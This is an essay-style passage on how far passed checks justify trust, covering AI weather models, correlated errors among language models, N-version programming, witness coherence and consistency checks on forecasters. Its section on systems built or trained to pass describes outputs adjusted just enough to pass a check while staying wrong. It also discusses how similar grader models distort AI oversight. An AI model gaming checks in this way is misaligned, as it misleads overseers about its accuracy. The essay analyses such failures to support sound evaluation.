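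*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined the size of quantities in Pangu's forecasts and found shortcomings. Pangu's grid points were about 30 km apart, but its forecasts were so smooth that the smallest features they resolved were around 500 to 700 km across. Its winds weakened as it forecast further ahead, and the balance between wind and pressure was off. In a forecast five and a half days ahead, Pangu gave Typhoon Doksuri a central pressure of 986 hPa. The conventional model forecast 957 hPa, and the real typhoon reached 944 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger typhoon).

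Bonavita argues that Pangu's good scores came partly from this smoothness. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, lowering the pressure there by 40 hPa, or to miss it completely. A forecaster who guesses one of the two outcomes is off by 40 half the time, so her mean squared error is 800. A forecaster who always predicts a drop of 20, which never happens, is off by 20 every time, so her mean squared error is only 400. In general, if an outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, predicting the average gives a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, while an independent forecast that varies as much as reality gives $2\sigma^2$.

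The physical check and the score can therefore favor different forecasts. The smooth forecast may be better for someone who wants the temperature over the next few days and whose losses are proportional to the square of the error, but it is dangerous for someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast, because it makes the worst storms look mild.

However, Pangu also smoothed out detail that was still predictable, which goes beyond sensible hedging. Bonavita compared Pangu with the average of many runs of the conventional model, which also blurs whatever differs between runs. For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, that average kept the fine detail that Pangu had already lost.

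Newer models have reduced the problem without removing it. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) describes a model with a 1 km grid for Switzerland that matches or beats the operational models on most measures, but still weakens peaks in rain and mountain wind. According to the paper, probabilistic models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one compromise, should do better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports tests of four recent models of that type. Some of them produced a realistic total energy but an unrealistic flow of energy between large and small weather systems, which a check on the total alone would have missed.

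### The missing butterfly effect

In the atmosphere, very small disturbances grow fast, especially in thunderstorms, and after about two weeks they affect weather patterns across the planet. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the measurements. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. The differences grew so slowly that after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too small. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

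A larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six AI models for six signs of the effect. None showed all six in a physically consistent way. Pangu and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, showed none. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, came closest to the fast early growth, and its forecasts implied a limit of about 15 days, close to the conventional model's 12 to 13 days. A tester who checked only those two signs might have passed it. But the growth should have been concentrated where it was raining, and it was not. It came from rounding errors and other numerical noise in the graphics processor. Two other models lost their fast growth entirely when run on an ordinary processor.

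Selz and Craig do not think this makes the models unfit for daily forecasting. Today's measurements are so uncertain that the errors they introduce outweigh the butterfly effect. The effect would dominate only if the uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its present level. At present levels, Pangu's errors grew at a mostly realistic rate, and in the later study errors in all six models grew realistically after the first two days. The tropics and situations such as heavy thunderstorms over North America may be exceptions, because small errors can matter more there.

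The models probably failed because they could not have learned the effect from any training data. Records of past weather are uncertain, and never contain two atmospheres that differ by only a thousandth of that uncertainty. For the same reason, the usual forecast scores can't detect the failure.

The failure does matter to a scientist who wants to know how far ahead weather is predictable in principle. It could also matter to an agency deciding how much to spend on better measurements. The AI models may give a reasonable answer for modest improvements, because in the conventional model, as in the AI models, each halving of the uncertainty adds about as much forecast time as the last until the uncertainty has fallen to a tenth. Beyond that point the gains shrink in the conventional model but not in Pangu and Aurora, so those two models would overstate the value of further spending.

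An agency choosing where to put a new satellite needs a model with a different property. The agency has to know whether correctly measuring one quantity, such as temperature, would also improve the forecast of others, such as wind. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested this by giving four AI models perfect values for one quantity partway through a 60-day forecast. The two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, passed the correction on to other quantities in a sensible way, even in the tropics. Aurora is therefore a promising tool for planning satellites even though it shows no butterfly effect, and an expert could not have predicted either result from the other.

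### Whether good results make failed checks irrelevant

A user may object that she doesn't care how a model works as long as its forecasts come true, and some evidence supports her. Chemists can use an earlier model, AlphaFold 2, to predict a protein's structure and then search for drugs that fit it. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that ligand poses were less accurate in these predicted structures than in experimental ones, but that searches with either found about as many new ligands, of similar quality. An expert who had rejected AlphaFold 2 because of the pose test would have given up a tool that worked for finding new ligands.

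*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about how an AI system works is useful but should not decide whether people may use it, especially if they can check its outputs independently. The paper draws a comparison with surgeons, since nobody demands a theory of a surgeon's mind before letting her operate. Hospitals look at her training and results, and can withdraw her licence.

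I think this is right where results are available for the cases that matter. But results cover only the conditions in which somebody measured them. If a share $w_g$ of the expert's cases comes from group $g$, and the system succeeds on a share $s_g$ of that group, her overall success rate is

$$\sum_g w_g\, s_g.$$

A benchmark with no cases from a group provides no estimate of $s_g$. DiffDock produced close and physically possible poses for 47% of the well-known complexes and 12% of the new ones. If those rates carry over, a laboratory where nine in ten complexes are new should expect about 16%. Konrad and colleagues themselves hold that permission should cover only a specific use. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve another task correctly.

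A failed physical check can point to groups of cases where good results may not carry over. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) describes such tests as a way to ensure that models get "the right answers for the right reasons", and notes that AI weather models have trouble with the rarest extremes. But neither passing nor failing proves how well the system will do on unfamiliar cases. Pangu's hurricanes developed realistically in one study, but its forecast of a real typhoon was far too weak in another.

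The weight an expert should give the check also depends on how soon she will see results herself. A forecaster can compare a model with the actual weather every day, and a chemist can test a promising drug in the laboratory, so both will soon learn whether a failed check was a false alarm. Someone using an AI model to study the climate of 2080 can't do this. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), Henn, Bretherton and colleagues compared AI models on the climate from 1979 to 2024 and found that they reproduced it about as well as a conventional model. But some underestimated the warming over that period, and the models' predictions diverged on conditions outside the training data. Their good scores for past decades do not show which of those predictions to use.

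## What several passed checks add up to

An expert rarely has only one pass to go on. She may have run the same check on hundreds of cases, run several checks on one output, or asked several models the same question and found that they agree. How much confidence the additional passes add depends mainly on whether the later checks could have caught a mistake that the earlier ones missed.

### Many passes of one check

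Suppose a system breaks a rule in a share $p$ of cases, and a tester draws $n$ cases at random. The probability that she sees no violation is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, she sets this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 passes and no violation, she can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, she needs 3,000 passes.

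Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report that a new operation has caused no complications so far, but only for more than 30 cases. For ten cases, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

The rule limits the rate of violations, not the rate of errors. If the check catches a share $c$ of wrong outputs, the error rate after $n$ passes can be as high as $3/(nc)$. For a check that catches 60% of errors, 300 passes put the error rate below about 1.7%. If the check catches only 10% of errors, the same 300 passes put the limit at 10%, and if it catches none, they don't limit the error rate.

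The cases also have to be independent and equally likely to produce a violation, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions make 300 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than ten cases would. The limit also applies only to cases like those sampled, so it doesn't cover questions in another language or inputs chosen to make the system fail.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the violation rate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who base a decision on the upper limit to be careful may make a worse one. Suppose System A had no violations in 300 cases, while a very large test has shown that System B violates the same rule 0.8% of the time. An expert who uses the 1% upper limit as System A's rate will choose System B. But if she thought every violation rate equally plausible before the test, there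 is now a 91% chance ($1 - 0.992^{301}$) that System A's rate is below 0.8%. The paper also advises against starting from that neutral assumption when something better is available, such as the record of the system's previous version.

### Different checks on one output

When an output passes several checks, the odds formula needs the probability that a right output passes all of them and the probability that a wrong one does. For two checks,

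$$\frac{P(\text{both pass} \mid R)}{P(\text{both pass} \mid W)} = \frac{P(\text{pass}_1 \mid R)}{P(\text{pass}_1 \mid W)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}_2 \mid R, \text{pass}_1)}{P(\text{pass}_2 \mid W, \text{pass}_1)}.$$

The expert may multiply the two checks' individual likelihood ratios only if, once she knows whether the output is right, the first result doesn't change the probability of the second. The results may still be correlated across all outputs, because two good checks both respond to errors and so will often fail together.

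Suppose an expert has three checks that each miss 40% of errors and pass 95% of right outputs, like the check from the labelled sample. The system is wrong 20% of the time, so 1,000 outputs include 800 right ones and 200 wrong ones.

If the checks' results are independent of one another among right outputs and among wrong ones, about 686 of the 800 right outputs pass all three checks ($800 \times 0.95^3$), and so do about 13 of the 200 wrong ones ($200 \times 0.4^3$). An output that passes all three therefore has a 12.8/698.7, or 1.8%, chance of being wrong.

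If the checks are duplicates, they all pass the same 760 right and 80 wrong outputs. The chance that a passing output is wrong is 9.5%, the same as after one check.

Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the system repeats them under every change the checks make. Each check still misses 40% of errors overall, so it must miss a share $q$ of the visible ones such that

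$$0.3 + 0.7q = 0.4, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

If the checks miss visible errors independently, all three miss $0.3 + 0.7 \times (1/7)^3$, or 30.2%, of the 200 errors. About 60 wrong outputs and 686 right ones then pass all three checks, so an output that passes has an 8.1% chance of being wrong.

| How the checks miss errors | Right outputs that pass all three | Wrong outputs that pass all three | Chance of error |
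|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 686 | 13 | 1.8% |
| Always the same ones | 760 | 80 | 9.5% |
| 30% invisible to all, the rest independently | 686 | 60 | 8.1% |

An expert who measured each check separately would get the same two rates in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, she has to run all the checks on the same wrong outputs and count how many get past every check. Out of 40 wrong outputs, she should expect about three to do so if the misses are independent, 12 if 30% of errors are invisible to the checks, and 16 if the checks are duplicates. Even a sample this small is usually enough to rule out independence if that assumption is badly wrong.

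### When another check is worth running

Consider only the outputs that have passed every check so far. If a new check catches a share $d$ of the wrong ones and flags a share $a$ of the right ones, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by

$$\frac{1-a}{1-d}.$$

This is above one only if $d$ is greater than $a$, meaning that the new check catches errors the others missed at a higher rate than it raises false alarms. How many errors it catches when run alone doesn't matter.

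In the example with invisible errors, 722 right outputs and about 63 wrong ones pass the first two checks, so the chance of error among them is 8.0%. The third check catches 60% of all errors when run alone, but only about 2.4 of these 63, or 4%, and it also flags 5% of the right outputs. The chance of error among the outputs that pass all three checks therefore rises from 8.0% to 8.1%.

The third check still stops two or three errors, so whether it is worth running depends on the costs. At the earlier figures of $30 per review and $400 per uncaught error, reviewing the roughly 39 outputs it flags costs about $1,160 and prevents about $980 in losses. The expert would do better without the check, even if it were free to run.

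A check with a much worse record could help far more. Suppose it catches only the 60 errors that the other checks cannot catch, which is 30% of the total, and flags 5% of correct outputs. Adding it after the first two checks would cut the chance of error from 8.0% to 0.4%. An expert who already has a paraphrase check should therefore look for one that works differently, such as a negative control, before adding another set of paraphrases.

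### Whether agreeing witnesses are telling the truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, describes three unreliable witnesses. One says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he has a gun, and the third that he deposited a large sum in his bank account shortly afterwards. Most of us would suspect John, although we would not have trusted any of the three witnesses alone.

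C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that coherence, the fit between reports, can strengthen credibility the reports already have but cannot create it. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will make truth the only available explanation, even if no single report had any credibility to begin with.

Olsson sides with Lewis and sets out two conditions. Each report must depend directly only on the fact it is about, so that once this fact is settled, the other facts and the other reports make no difference. This is the same conditional independence that allows an expert to multiply likelihood ratios. Each report $E$ of a claim $A$ must also be partially reliable:

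$$1 > P(A \mid E) > P(A).$$

If the witnesses made up their story together, its coherence is no more evidence of truth than the coherence of a novel. If each report is certain to be true, coherence can't make it more probable. If each report is worthless as evidence, its likelihood ratio is one, and multiplying ones gives one, so under Olsson's conditions the combined reports of BonJour's witnesses are also worthless.

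BonJour's intuition can hold if we relax the assumption of independence. Suppose one of ten people committed a crime, each equally likely. Two witnesses are either both honest, with probability 10%, or both liars who each name an innocent person at random. One witness alone is no better than a guess, because she names the culprit 10% of the time. The two witnesses agree if they are honest (10%) or if they are liars who happen to choose the same innocent person ($0.9 \times 1/9$, also 10%). These two cases are equally likely, so if both witnesses name Steve, the chance that he did it rises from 10% to 50%.

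The example doesn't contradict Olsson, because either both witnesses are honest or neither is, so their reports are not independent given the facts. If each witness's honesty were independent of the other's, the chance would stay at 10%. Michael Huemer, whose argument Olsson generalises, acknowledges in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* on Fake Nous that the argument needs this independence assumption. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that the negative results also don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details.

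Even with independent and partially reliable sources, coherence has no fixed value as evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider $n$ sources that each report one claim. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the claims are false. Let $x$ be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true (the reverse of the likelihood ratio used so far). Then

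$$P(\text{all claims true} \mid \text{all reports}) = \frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} a_i x^i}.$$

Three independent checks on a single output are the special case where all three reports are true or all are false. With $a_0 = 0.8$, $a_3 = 0.2$ and $x = 0.4/0.95$, the formula gives 98.2%, which matches the earlier 1.8% chance of error.

Bovens and Hartmann then compare two pairs of claims:

| | Both true | One false | Both false | Both true after reports, $x = 0.1$ | Both true after reports, $x = 0.5$ |
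|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 74% | 35% |
| Pair B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 29% |

The claims in Pair B are nearly always either both true or both false, so most people would probably call that pair more coherent. Pair B is more likely to be true if the sources are good, because two good sources will rarely both be wrong. If the sources are poor, it is less likely to be true, because it was less plausible at the start. So no ranking of the pairs by coherence can be right in both cases.

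The two philosophers anticipate the reply that one should compare only sets of claims that were equally plausible beforehand. This restriction works for pairs of claims but fails for sets of three or more. So an expert can't tell how far to trust a long AI-written report just from how well its parts fit together. She also needs some idea of how reliable each part is.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

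Engineers once hoped to get independent evidence that an output was correct by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Some advocates also proposed it as a way around the oracle problem. They reasoned that two programs were unlikely to contain the same fault, so a tester could run both on many cases and assume the output was right whenever they agreed.

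Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

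Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong at limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Every shared fault the researchers found in their preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so recruiting from two places did not prevent these faults.

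Comparing two versions would still have been a good check. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test slightly less than 2% of the time, so a comparison would have exposed at least 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.05%. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the number of joint failures by a factor of about 35, which matters a great deal if the program controls a weapon.

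Knight and Leveson warn that the result comes from one application and may not extend to others. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't easily settle the matter for very reliable programs. By the rule of three, showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take 3 billion tests without a joint failure.

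N-version programming went out of fashion outside safety-critical work partly because $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply, so it matters whether the models share mistakes too.

### Agreement between language models

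Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to be wrong on the same questions, or to choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose each model is right on 70% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the earlier formula gives a 94% chance that an answer they share is right. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the chance falls to 90%. If they are also both wrong on 20% of the questions, instead of the 9% that independence implies, it falls to 83%.

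The 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time on the first and 13% on the second.

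Part of the excess may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would also lead two strangers to choose the same one. The reason doesn't matter to an expert who wants to know how strong the agreement is as evidence. But Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and, where known, architecture and size.

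Shared mistakes also distort results when one model grades another without an answer key, because the grader will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In the same study, the grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would explain. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their measure is

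$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 9.7/18.7, or 0.52, about half of the largest possible excess. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its chosen answer.)

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that $\kappa$ rose with accuracy. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. Models more similar to the grader received higher grades, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative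 Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against an answer key, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Studies from 2026 find shared errors in newer models and in specialised subjects. Ding reports, from a small exploratory test, that GPT-4.1 models and the two smaller of three Claude models gave the same confident wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the wrong answer to 172 of them. So at least 5.7% of their unanimous answers were wrong, and the share is higher if they disagreed on any of the questions.

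In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

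Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. After adjusting for models' other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer on their leaderboards only about two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean customer-support conversations against written rules, and found that models from different providers agreed about as much as models from the same one. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because it counts agreement on right verdicts as well as wrong ones.

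In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict, without labelled answers, which models would share errors. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program shrank two models' texts together than separately. Texts with many patterns in common compress well together. They adjusted for how well the program compressed the same characters in random order.

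They then compared these distances with the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. They used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where zero is chance, shared error averaged 0.167 among pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 among pairs with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost none of the shared error on their own.

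The relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning, and even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. An expert could use the method to draw up a shortlist of second models. To choose one, she should test the candidates on questions her present model got wrong and see which gets the most right, or at least answers differently, because she will be alerted to a mistake only if the two models disagree.

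## Systems built or trained to pass

When an expert measures how often right and wrong outputs pass a check, the result holds for the system as tested. If a developer then uses the same check to select, correct or train the system, wrong outputs will pass more often, and a pass will be weaker evidence that an output is right.

The check from the labelled sample passes 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so a pass raises the probability that an output is right from 80% to 90.5%. The developer could build this check into the product, so that the product releases only outputs that pass.

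The product might discard each output that fails and try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of being right, about 905 of every 1,000 released outputs will be right. The check improves the product, but running it again can't help identify the 95 wrong outputs, because every released output passes. An expert who knows that 90.5% of released outputs are right, and then counts the pass as further evidence, will wrongly raise the probability that an output is right to 96%.

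The product might instead change a failed output just enough to pass, for example by adjusting two conflicting numbers until they agree. If the wrong outputs stay wrong, every output passes but the accuracy is still 80%. An expert who relies on the old error rates will believe it is 90.5%. In both cases the likelihood ratio of a pass has fallen to one.

Training a system to pass a sanity check can correct its wrong outputs or make them pass while still wrong. Most right outputs already pass, so most of the possible gain in the training score comes from changing wrong ones, and the score rises by the same amount in either case. If 98% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones pass after training, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by less than 1.1.

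Choosing between systems can do similar damage without changing any of them. If a buyer had ranked the models in Lunardi and colleagues' study by consistency, the six that seem to have picked the same option every time would have been near the top.

### Ten checks on forecasts

Consistency is an attractive measure for forecasters because it can be checked immediately, while outcomes may take years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. The 2023 study that supplied the World Cup example, which shares two authors with this paper, used a different scale for each rule. That made violations hard to compare, so the 2024 paper measures them all in money.

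Suppose a market maker uses the forecaster's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $\ln p_1 - \ln p_0$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln(1-p_1) - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it does not. Let $a$ be the forecast for an event and $b$ the forecast for its negation. The trader moves the two prices to $q$ and $1-q$, which are consistent, and earns

$$2\ln q - \ln\bigl[a(1-b)\bigr] \quad\text{or}\quad 2\ln(1-q) - \ln\bigl[(1-a)\,b\bigr],$$

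depending on whether the event happens. Her guaranteed profit is highest when the two amounts are equal, and it is then

$$V = -2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Bigr).$$

If the forecasts are 50% and 60%, she moves them to about 45% and 55% and earns one cent whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count forecasts as a violation if she can earn about that much or more. Forecasts of 50% and 51% would earn her only a hundredth of a cent. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they would earn her almost six cents, because ten points matter more when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

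The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the outcomes became known in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, answered related questions separately, with various prompts. The researchers then correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, a measure of forecast error. A positive correlation means the less consistent forecasters were less accurate. In the table, $F$ is the forecast, and the last column shows whether a forecaster that always gives 50% would pass.

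| Check | Condition | Forecasting sites | News | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | $F(A) = F(B)$ if they mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | $F(A) \le F(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| And-or | $F(A) + F(B) = F(A \text{ or } B) + F(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| And | $F(A \text{ and } B)$ is within the limits set by $F(A)$ and $F(B)$ | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
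| Or | $F(A \text{ or } B)$ is within the limits set by $F(A)$ and $F(B)$ | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| But | $F(A \text{ or } B) = F(A) + F(B \text{ and not } A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | $F(A)\,F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Expected evidence | $F(A) = F(A \mid B)F(B) + F(A \mid \text{not } B)(1-F(B))$ | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
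| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the forecasters that did worse on the negation check tended to forecast better, even though negation is probably the first check most people would think of. The conditional check was a good indicator of forecasting performance on both sets of questions.

For comparison, the models' error rates on the MMLU benchmark, which doesn't measure consistency, had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together had only slightly higher correlations. With another measure of inconsistency, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from a consistent set, the ten checks reached 0.85 and 0.66. But ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions gave 40 correlations for a small group of forecasters, so the highest may be partly due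 to chance. Paleka and colleagues also note that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting, and that the pattern may not hold for later models.

They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. They point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. By the conditions in the table, it would also pass four more. It fails the "but" check, since 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5, and both conditional checks, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy. On the questions from forecasting sites, the two conditional checks again have the highest correlations, but the "but" check correlates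 poorly with accuracy. Ten checks are not many to generalise from, but it makes sense that a check is more informative if a forecaster can't pass it by giving the same answer to everything.

A forecaster that gives every question the same probability can't pass all ten checks, because the negation check requires that probability to be 50% and the "but" check requires it to be zero. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. But a consistent model can be wrong, or contain no information about the world. A program could treat every basic question as the toss of a fair coin, use the rules of probability to calculate answers to all the related questions, and pass all ten checks without knowing anything about politics or economics.

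### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, a developer might hope to make a forecaster more accurate by making it consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a program to do this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, the program generates a related one, such as the negation, gets a forecast for both, and replaces the original forecast with the price the trader would have moved it to.

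This procedure does not guarantee consistency even on the chosen check. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first forecast to about 55% by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 65% by comparing it with the third, so the corrected forecasts still differ by about ten points. The researchers therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times.

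The forecasts became more consistent with each repetition on the checks the program used. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both checks. But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A developer who judged progress by the negation check would have seen steady gains even though the forecasts were not reliably improving.

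Correcting the forecasts of the much newer GPT-5.1 did little more for accuracy in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

### Searching for knowledge through consistency

Some researchers have used consistency to find right answers instead of testing given ones. They hope that a language model's internal activations show which statements are true, even when its output is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) that needs no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and records the model's activations for both. After removing the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" statements, it looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ with the smallest average value of

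$$\bigl(p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the negation check. The second rules out the answer that always passes it, which is 50% for everything.

The objection to this method is that many things besides truth satisfy the condition. For each question, a direction can mark "Yes" as true and "No" as false, or the reverse, and both give a value of zero. Ten questions therefore have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, perfectly consistent sets of answers, including one in which every answer is wrong. The search can find only the sets that correspond to a direction in the activations, but many features other than truth may also correspond to one.

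*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) demonstrated the problem by adding a character's opinion to the prompt. CCS could then sort the statements by whether they agreed with the character and still satisfy the condition. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it tends to find the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge.

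Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success by adding a second requirement. Their method looks for a set of true-or-false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. For labels $y_i$ on examples $x_i$, it tries to maximise

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I,$$

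where $I$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the total and, at first, some that lower it, so that a bad start does not trap it. The researchers then trained a model on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on labels from outside and with CCS:

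| Task | Outside labels | Wen and colleagues' method | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Each outside label for the third task came from a single human annotator, and annotators often disagree. The test labels came from a majority vote of four. The researchers were so sceptical of the results that they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, which is harder to rule out.

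Logical consistency accounted for little of the method's success. When the researchers dropped it, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately. It was essential for comparing replies, but mainly because without it the method nearly always gave every example the same label. The researchers credit most of the success to the requirement that the labels predict one another.

Even with that requirement, the method finds only ideas that come naturally to the model. In another test, the poem that counted as "better" in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

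The same paper includes an example of judgments that were consistent but often wrong. Five people had to say which of two blog posts was written by a man. They never chose the first post over the second and also the second over the first, so they always passed the consistency check, but they were right only 60% of the time. The method was right about 80% of the time.

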